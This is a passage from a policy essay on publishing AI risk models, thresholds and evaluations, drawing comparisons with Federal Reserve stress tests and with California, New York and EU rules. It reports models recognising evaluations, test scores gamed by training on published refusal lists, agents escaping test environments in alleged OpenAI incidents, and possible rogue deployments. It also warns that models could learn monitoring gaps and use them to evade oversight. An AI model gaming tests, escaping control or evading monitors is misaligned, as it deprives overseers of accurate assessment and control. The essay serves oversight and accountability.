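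### The Federal Reserve's secret models

Regulators had to worry about a different kind of gaming with bank stress tests. The Federal Reserve regularly tests whether large American banks could survive a severe hypothetical recession. It announces the scenario, collects data from each bank and estimates the losses with its own models. Since 2020 the result has directly determined part of each bank's capital requirement.

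For years the Fed kept the details of these models secret. If its model predicted that a certain type of loan would lose 6% in a recession, when the true figure was 10%, a bank that knew this could sell loans for which the model correctly predicted a 10% loss and buy that type instead. The predicted losses on that part of its portfolio would fall by 40%, but the bank would be no safer. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, also worried in 2013 that banks might abandon their own risk models and copy the Fed's, which would leave them all with the same blind spots.

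The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams examined this choice in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their analysis, a regulator uses an imperfect model to judge whether a bank's risky investment is good for society. A bank that can see the model will make bad investments that the model wrongly passes, while a bank that can't see it may avoid good investments for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier, so fear alone doesn't justify disclosure. Some disclosure may still be best, for example when banks have a large appetite for risk. Such banks would make the risky investment even under secrecy, but might hold back if they could see that they would fail.

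Banks complained that the tests made their requirements unpredictable. In 2019 the Fed began to publish fuller descriptions of its models and the loss rates they gave for sample portfolios, though not the complete models. On 24 December 2024, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups sued the Fed. They argued that a model that determines a legal requirement is in effect a rule, and that the law obliges an agency to publish its rules and take comments on them. They said they had no objection to stress tests as such.

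The Fed had announced the day before that it would seek major changes. In October 2025 its board proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them, on any important changes to them, and on each year's scenario before the test. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the proposal and argued that it would weaken the tests. In February 2026 the board froze banks' test-based capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first correct the models in response to comments. So there is little evidence yet about how far banks will adjust their portfolios to fit published models.

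The Fed reversed its policy partly because of a concern about fairness that applies less to AI. A bank has a good claim to see the formula the Fed uses to decide how much capital the bank must hold. AI developers mostly write their own tests and thresholds, so they already know how they will be assessed.

The Fed's argument for secrecy supports keeping a test from the company being tested, which for AI means an outside evaluator withholding its questions from the developer. It is a poor reason for AI developers not to publish, because a developer that hides its own test from the public can still tune its models to that test.

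### What happens to a published test

Publishing the questions does carry a risk, because they may end up in the training data of later models. The effect depends on what the test measures. If the answers to a test of hacking ability leak, models will score higher and look more dangerous than they are. That wastes money and makes the measurement less accurate, but it errs on the side of caution. If the requests in a refusal test leak, a model can learn to refuse those requests while still answering similar ones, and it will look safer than it is. xAI's numerical limit on answering restricted queries has this weakness if the company trains on the queries it uses for the test.

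A developer that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous ability could also put less effort into testing. Results depend on the tools, instructions and number of attempts that testers give a model, and a team that stops early will get a lower score. The model may also behave differently in tests. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

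Murray and colleagues' cyber model would be easy to game if laws or company policies relied on it. A developer could leave hacking-competition puzzles, which make up one of the model's two benchmarks, out of its training data. This would lower the AI's score, and therefore the calculated damage, even if the AI remained nearly as useful to criminals. Publishing the link between score and damage shows developers which scores to lower, but it also lets critics see how much the estimate depends on two benchmarks and ask for others.

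Developers may respond to a published threshold by releasing models that score just below it. The threshold permits this, and it does no harm if the threshold is in the right place. It becomes gaming when a developer lowers the score without lowering the risk. Hiding the threshold from the public wouldn't prevent that, since the developer knows where it is.

### A threshold under revision

Developers can also change the threshold itself. The clearest record of this concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research, because the company keeps a list of changes at the end of its policy. The main revisions that Anthropic describes there are:

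| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | Rapid progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks |
| March 2025 | Splits it into full automation of entry-level research and dramatic acceleration | To separate two levels of ability and say more about the safeguards for each |
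| April 2026 | Changes how the company judges whether a model has met the threshold | To match its original intent better |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing | Such a trend may well continue without accelerating |

Since July there have been two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI progress to double in speed, provided that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

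Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

The July change matters if progress would have slowed without AI's help. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI, but stays at ninefold with it. AI has then doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain would take two years at the slower rate. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

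That is a reasonable account of what the company wants to detect. But a developer whose AI does half the work of making its successor has a serious oversight problem even if the overall pace isn't rising, and the new wording doesn't cover that case.

The August risk report covers 15 July, a week after the change took effect. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

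METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its November review, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. It also thought the public report understated the acceleration. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

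"Less than two" is true of 1.97, but it misleads readers. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The figure could easily have come out above two. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anyone who wanted a figure above or below two could therefore have found a respectable analysis to support it.

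The wording of the threshold is also open to argument. It requires progress to be twice as fast as both the fastest extended progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much and the progress it would expect now without AI's contribution. METR estimated very roughly that AI accounted for 80% of the increase in pace by October. If progress was then exactly twice as fast as before, and the contributions simply add up, it would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. Progress would then meet the first requirement but not the second, because it was only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. To meet both, it would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before.

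Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compared the pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. A company and a critic could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

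On 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a filing eight days earlier, it had warned only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Two days after the announcement, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic states that it does not think this model meets the threshold, though with some uncertainty. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Both assessments are compatible with the announcement, because expected acceleration across several models can meet the threshold.

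Acting on a forecast is sensible here, since a benchmark trend appears only after the research that produced it. But METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much faster it expects progress to become. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning behind the company's most important threshold decision so far.

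### Honest and convenient revision

A company may have good reasons to move a threshold, but it can usually offer some even when its real reasons are bad, so its stated reasons are weak evidence. The timing of the change is better evidence. A change made before anyone has relevant test results can't be a response to them, but one made when a model is close to the threshold might be. Readers can also check whether the company ever makes a threshold stricter, reports what the old wording would have implied, and keeps the safeguards that wording would have required.

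By these standards, Anthropic's record on the research threshold is mixed. It revised the threshold twice in four months as its models approached it, and the July change removed one way of meeting it. But the company published each change and later declared the threshold met when it could have argued otherwise. By then a declaration also had smaller consequences for the company, because it had already dropped its general commitment to pause, partly to remove the incentive to avoid declaring a threshold crossed.

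The change to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons looks more convenient. Until May 2026 it covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report accepts that Anthropic's models may give such actors significant uplift but finds they don't meet the new threshold. The models may well have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better. That could also be true, because a model can help a team a good deal without replacing the specialist the team lacks.

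None of this establishes intent, because the public record can't show whether Anthropic would have made the same changes if its models had been far from the thresholds. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds that they think shouldn't count, and he has a point, because outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that binds a company only when it agrees with the result.

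### Remedies and their costs

Before testing a model, a developer could write down the score it expects, the risk each possible score would imply, and the score at which it would act. It could leave a sealed copy with an auditor if the details were sensitive. This would prevent it from choosing between an estimate of 1.1 and one of 2.9 after seeing which was convenient. The developer could still skew the estimates in advance, because it usually has a fair idea from training how a model will do.

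Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in 2024. It argued that they can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. These are real drawbacks, especially when models improve within months. But a developer could still use a better test if it also reported the result of the one it had planned to use.

Version histories are much easier to publish. Outsiders can discuss Anthropic's revisions only because the company publishes a list of changes, but in the April entry it just calls them "mostly clarificatory" with some substantive ones, so readers have to find both versions and compare them. A better entry would print the old and new wording together and give the status of every current model under both. Anthropic already does part of this for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves, for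 example, the original wording of a goal to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters do. The goal was due in January 2027, and Anthropic marked it complete in October 2026. Readers can compare what the company claims to have done with what it promised. The main drawback is embarrassment, though maintaining an old test alongside a new one also takes staff time.

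The study of shared loans suggests that independent re-estimation is the best protection against shading. When two organisations estimate the same risk and only one gains from a low figure, a consistent gap between their estimates is informative. In a small-scale example, METR showed that a figure described as "less than two" was 1.97 just by recalculating it from the company's own numbers.

This kind of review is slow and depends on access. METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR more access than it had expected, including scores for unreleased models and time with researchers, but could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers also had to trust METR's judgement. That is better than having to trust Anthropic's, as they did before, but it doesn't let them check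 the estimate.

An evaluator's closeness to the developer is also a problem. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In a review of research on bank regulation, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits the banks' discretion. An evaluator appointed and paid by a regulator would have more distance from the developer, but it might have more trouble hiring people who understand the models.

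Regulators can also limit how much a company gains from a low estimate. In a Cato Institute summary of their study, Behn and colleagues favour simpler, more transparent rules over elaborate ones. A leverage ratio, for instance, requires a bank to hold a minimum amount of capital whatever its models show. The final Basel III rules, agreed in 2017, let banks keep their models but stop them from reducing risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate required capital, below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. An AI developer could similarly commit to a minimum set of safeguards for any model above a capability threshold, and use its risk estimate only to add to them. The developer would sometimes pay for safeguards that a model didn't need, but an estimate that was biased downwards would do less damage.

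The most promising remedy for tuning to the test is to publish the risk model and hide most of the test questions. Readers would see the formula, the threshold, the type and difficulty of the tasks, and a few examples. An outside evaluator would keep the remaining questions from the developer and the public, and could then compare results on the published and hidden questions. Suppose an AI model answers 4 of 200 forbidden requests (2%) on a published list and 24 of 200 (12%) on a hidden list of the same difficulty. That difference is too large to be chance, and the most likely explanation is that the developer trained the model on the published list or on very similar requests.

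Keeping test questions hidden prevents outsiders from noticing when one is badly written or has the wrong answer. An evaluator that runs its test on the developer's servers also reveals the questions to the developer, so it has to keep writing new ones. This is expensive, because a good task may take a specialist days to prepare. The evaluator could publish old questions once it stops using them, so that critics can at least check later whether the test was any good.

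## What to withhold, from whom, and what the law requires

Besides hidden test questions, a developer may want to withhold parts of a risk model that could help an attacker, expose the company's own security, reveal trade secrets or be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Each of these concerns applies to only some parts of the calculation, so "safety and security" doesn't justify withholding the whole calculation.

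### Details that would help an attacker

A risk model's estimates for each stage would help someone planning a cyberattack or a weapon, because they show which route fails least often, which stage stops most people and where an AI model helps most. A list of the kinds of request that get past a company's classifiers would be just as useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such facts information hazards, meaning true information that can cause harm if it spreads.

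Totals reveal much less. Suppose an attack has five stages and the developer publishes only that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Attackers might get through each stage about a quarter of the time, or four stages might be easy and the fifth might stop 999 attackers in 1,000. An attacker who sees only the total can't tell which. The risk tolerance and the decision rule reveal even less, because they describe what the company will accept and do, not how an attack works. The width of the range, the damage from a typical attack and the number of criminal groups also seldom help attackers. For instance, Anthropic's three published ranges for novel weapons don't help anyone choose a method.

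A series of totals can reveal more than a single total. If a developer publishes an estimate of $50 million a year in added losses, introduces a new check on suspicious accounts and then publishes an estimate of $48 million, anyone can work out that the check stops only 4% of the loss. Such differences are useful to readers, but this one also reveals that a safeguard hardly works. A developer can avoid this by reporting the combined effect of several changes.

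A useful test in doubtful cases is how hard it would be for an attacker to learn the same thing another way. Anyone with an account can roughly measure how often a model refuses forbidden requests, so OpenAI probably gave attackers little help by publishing Astra's refusal rate. Finding out which laboratory step defeats most amateurs could take specialists months, and a published answer would save an attacker that work.

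How long to withhold details also depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness they reveal. A company can patch a software flaw or retrain a classifier and then publish the details. Few biological weaknesses can be fixed this way, so some details about pathogens may have to stay private indefinitely.

The stage-by-stage estimates are also the ones critics most need. A virologist who sees only the total can't tell that the modellers have badly misjudged one stage. A developer can reduce this problem by combining neighbouring stages into a few groups and publishing a probability for each. It can also publish how much the total changes when the estimate for the least certain stage changes, without naming that stage. SaferAI went further and published its ransomware model in detail, which seems reasonable because public catalogues already describe the stages of a ransomware attack. For biological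 weapons, someone qualified still has to check the full model in private.

### Security arrangements and trade secrets

Other inputs describe the company's own defences. The chance that someone steals a model depends on who can reach its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and on how quickly the security team would notice. Those details would help a thief, but the company's estimate of a 1% to 5% annual chance of theft would help very little. Similarly, a company can safely disclose that it monitors 90% of what its AI agents do internally, but it should not publicly describe the other 10% until it has closed the gap.

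Another reason for care is that a later model could learn about the gaps from its training data and, if it were inclined to evade oversight, would know where to try.

Trade secrets are, roughly, facts that are valuable because competitors don't know them and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. In a risk model, these might include the scores of unreleased models, the number of users on each platform, the computing budget and the design of a classifier. Many other inputs don't qualify, because a rival gains no commercial advantage from knowing a developer's estimate of the number of ransomware gangs or the number of expected deaths at which the developer would stop.

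When an input is commercially sensitive, a developer can often publish a range or a ratio instead. For example, a reader checking an estimate of misuse may need to know that classifiers cover 80% of traffic, but not how much traffic there is. A harder problem is that developers can also redact figures that are embarrassing but not trade secrets. Readers can't distinguish these redactions from ones that protect trade secrets unless somebody outside the company has seen the redacted figures.

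### What three sets of rules require

California's law, New York's law and the European Union's code of practice do not require developers to publish numerical risk estimates or the calculations behind them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and decide on release. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

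A verbal rating can probably satisfy the duty to summarise results. If an assessment produced a probability, a summary that left it out might well be misleading, but the statute doesn't address this case. This gives companies a poor incentive, since they can avoid the question by never calculating a probability.

The definition of catastrophic risk has a size but no probability. It covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

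- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A risk model built for another purpose may not match this definition. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people, so a model built around it could omit an accident that kills 200, which California counts. Conversely, most of the nine cyber scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled would probably fall outside the law, because human criminals or spies direct the attacks. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 without publishing anything about AI-assisted ransomware.

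Developers also have to assess the risk from models they use internally. They send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The state's public records law doesn't apply to the summaries, so the public has no right to see even a summary of the risk from a powerful model that a company uses but hasn't released.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which SB 53 created, lets a developer redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Fear of being sued is not a permitted reason to redact. But these limits apply only to the documents the law requires, and a developer that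 doesn't want to publish its risk calculation can leave it out of them.

SB 53 could still make publication binding through a developer's own framework. A large developer must comply with its framework, so if it promises there to publish its risk estimate and assumptions with every model, breaking the promise is a violation. Some companies will respond by promising less. A company could also amend its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

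An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and noted that legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the law is meant to let companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. They say California still has to settle, among other questions, how detailed the frameworks should be, and they think the state needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models.

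The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same grounds for redaction, and it requires the same published summaries and similar confidential reports on internal use. But it also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and safeguards, and it raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

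New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, and the office may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could perhaps require numerical estimates without a new statute, although developers might challenge such a rule in court. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it should have some staff who are used to questioning a company's risk models.

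The European code comes closest to asking for a quantitative risk model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories must define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and justify their criteria for judging a risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories choose the acceptable level themselves but have to fix it in advance.

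Companies must then model each risk and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so "unlikely but severe" could be enough. The code is more specific about dates. A company's framework must include estimates of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, given as time ranges or probability distributions, for example. The company must also give the assumptions and uncertainties behind these estimates.

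The EU's AI Office sees far more than the public does. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice give it their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. According to the law firm BCLP, they also send it a report with their risk analysis before they put a model on the market. The public gets summaries of the two documents, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Signatories must publish these summaries only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove details that are commercially sensitive or whose release would weaken their safeguards.

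| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary route to complying with the AI Act |
| What the public gets | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where necessary |
| What the government gets | Confidential summaries on internal use | The same | Unredacted framework and a risk report for each model |
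| Must the developer estimate probability? | No | No | Yes, but words are enough |
| Must it publish a number or a calculation? | No | No | No |

The European requirement could become stricter even if its text stays the same. The code often expects signatories to use methods that are at least state of the art. If several developers began to publish sound quantitative models, the AI Office could more easily argue that a rating in words no longer met that standard. A developer's lawyers may see this as a reason not to publish first.

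### What can end up in court

Those lawyers already have lawsuits to worry about. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. In October, at least eight more states filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They contend, among other things, that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had built in protections for children, was reviewing its misaligned models, and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face.

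California followed in November with a lawsuit over that attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so older, broader laws may also apply to a company's safety statements.

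The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations, which challenge broad reassurances about testing and oversight. If the developer had instead written "we estimate a 5% to 20% chance per year that an agent gets out of a test environment, assuming our monitoring works on weekends", prosecutors would have had a much narrower claim to challenge. Stating that assumption might also have led the developer to check it. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a published calculation is decent evidence of both.

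But an estimate can also prove that a company knew about a danger. In its complaint, California cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the attack was foreseeable. If OpenAI had published a probability, California would surely have quoted it. Jurors may also dislike the idea of calculating an acceptable number of deaths. In 2000 the economist Kip Viscusi reported experiments in which mock jurors gave companies little credit for analysing a risk before accepting it. They also tended to award higher damages when the company had placed a higher value on a life, even though a higher value should make a company more careful.

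Secrecy protects developers less than it seems to, because courts and prosecutors can demand internal documents. Fortune (2026) reported that several states had already subpoenaed OpenAI by June. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's preparedness team admitting that testing of an earlier model was "squeezed". If a company publicly gave assurances of safety while privately estimating a 1% risk, that would look considerably worse in court than publishing the estimate. A company could protect itself completely only by never making the estimate, but then it would be managing a catastrophic risk without trying to find out how large it was.

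Legislators could reduce this incentive. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident already does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. A law could similarly prevent plaintiffs from using a published risk estimate by itself as evidence of fault, while leaving the company fully liable for negligence and for estimates it knew to be false. Victims would lose one piece of evidence, but the company might never have produced it without such a rule.

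### What a share sale changes

Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. Under US securities law, a company that does so is liable to investors for anything materially false or misleading in its registration statement (the document it files before the sale), even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone. A casual line on a website about how safe a model is carries more legal risk if that document repeats or contradicts it.

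A risk estimate is an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still be misleading if the company omits facts about how it reached the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. "We believe the risk is very low" might therefore be misleading if the company didn't disclose that its senior experts were evenly split, or that the assessment had skipped a large platform. Publishing the assumptions, the range and the disagreement along with the rating makes it harder to claim that the company hid the basis for the rating.

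In practice, a filing may do more to add warnings than to improve the estimates. Companies protect themselves by listing everything that might go wrong, usually without probabilities. Anthropic's first filed warning about its research threshold is typical. The legal protection that US companies normally have for forward-looking statements doesn't cover an initial public offering, so a company has a motive to hold back new forecasts until afterward.

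Securities law protects investors, who need to know about dangers that could cost the company money. A catastrophe would do that, but most of the damage from an epidemic or an attack on a power grid would fall on people who own no shares, and a company can lose only what it is worth. A filing could therefore include everything material to investors and still omit the expected number of deaths.

### Between secrecy and full release

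A company can withhold the hazardous parts of a risk model from the public and still show them to someone outside the company. The simplest arrangement is to show them only to a regulator, which can demand documents, may have intelligence about attackers that the company lacks, and can act on what it finds. But a regulator may be understaffed, or unwilling to publish bad news about an industry it wants to promote, as the US nuclear authorities were in 1965. It also needs the actual calculation. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, which don't contain enough detail to rerun the calculation.

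Delaying publication works well for information that will stop being sensitive. A developer can publish the details of a jailbreak after fixing it, and an unreleased model's scores after releasing the model. Central banks release some staff forecasts years later for a similar reason. California and New York require companies to keep unredacted text for five years, so they will at least still have the material during that time. Delay doesn't help people who want to object before they are exposed to a risk, and it doesn't suit biological details that will be as dangerous in five years as they are now.

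A third arrangement is to let independent evaluators work with a company's private material and publish their conclusions. The largest trial so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored them.

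METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. This conclusion is unflattering to the companies, so their lack of a veto probably mattered.

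The report begins with a statement that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This doesn't reveal any secrets, but it rules out the possibility that a company had cut decisive evidence against those conclusions.

METR openly acknowledges the trial's weaknesses. Any company could redact or anonymise its information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It did some of this to preserve the good working relationships on which its access depends.

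Companies could also leave silently before approving any disclosure, so readers know that four companies stayed but not whether any others withdrew. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published sample will look safer than the industry is. Requiring the evaluator to name every company that started would remove this problem, though it might deter some companies from starting.

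Terms like these vary by project. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. For its May review of the case on automated research, METR had access to five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the autumn, METR disclosed how much of its best evidence on the pace of AI research Anthropic had redacted, so readers at least learned how much weight to give the public version.

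It is even better if the evaluator can say whether the hidden evidence makes the risk look higher or lower, as METR did in October for Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto that review and didn't use it, but a less confident company might have. An evaluator's contract should rule out a veto and limit redactions to a fixed list of grounds. The list in California's law is a reasonable model. The evaluator should also be free to state how many redactions the company made on each ground and how the redacted material changes the apparent risk.

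### A public summary with a private annex

These arrangements work best in combination. A developer can publish a version of its risk model that readers can recalculate, and put the hazardous or commercially sensitive inputs in an annex for evaluators and the regulator. The following division would suit most risk models for misuse:

| Part of the risk model | Public version | Private annex | Later release |
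|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance and decision rule | Full, before testing | Nothing extra | Not needed |
| Total, range and chance of exceeding the tolerance | Full | Nothing extra | Not needed |
| Baseline harm and damage per event | Full | Any government intelligence | If the government agrees |
| Chance of success at each stage | A few combined groups | Every stage and route | Cyber: after fixes. Biology: perhaps never |
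| Safeguard failures | Overall rate | Rate by method, with known gaps | Once the company closes the gaps |
| Unreleased models' scores and user numbers | Ranges or ratios | Exact figures | When the model comes out |
| Experts' individual answers | Anonymous, for the combined groups | Full, with reasons | With the stage estimates |
| Formula and code | A version that runs on the public inputs | Full version | With the stage estimates |

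The public version should produce nearly the same total as the private one. If the combined groups total $50 million a year and the full model totals $80 million, the developer has either simplified too much or made a mistake. The evaluator can report the gap without revealing any individual stage.

After an accident, a company could be tempted to change the annex in its own favor. To guard against this, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the day of release. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. When the company later opens the annex, or a court orders it to, anyone can check that it is the original. Publishing the hash takes almost no effort and reveals none of the contents.

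An annex also exposes dangerous material to more people, each of whom could leak it or have a computer hacked. Evaluators of biological risk may need security clearances and secure rooms, which small organisations rarely have. For the most sensitive biological estimates, having two or three specialists read the annex at the company or at a government site may be safer than giving copies to several organisations. Those specialists should still be able to publish whether they agree with the total, and by roughly what factor they would change it.
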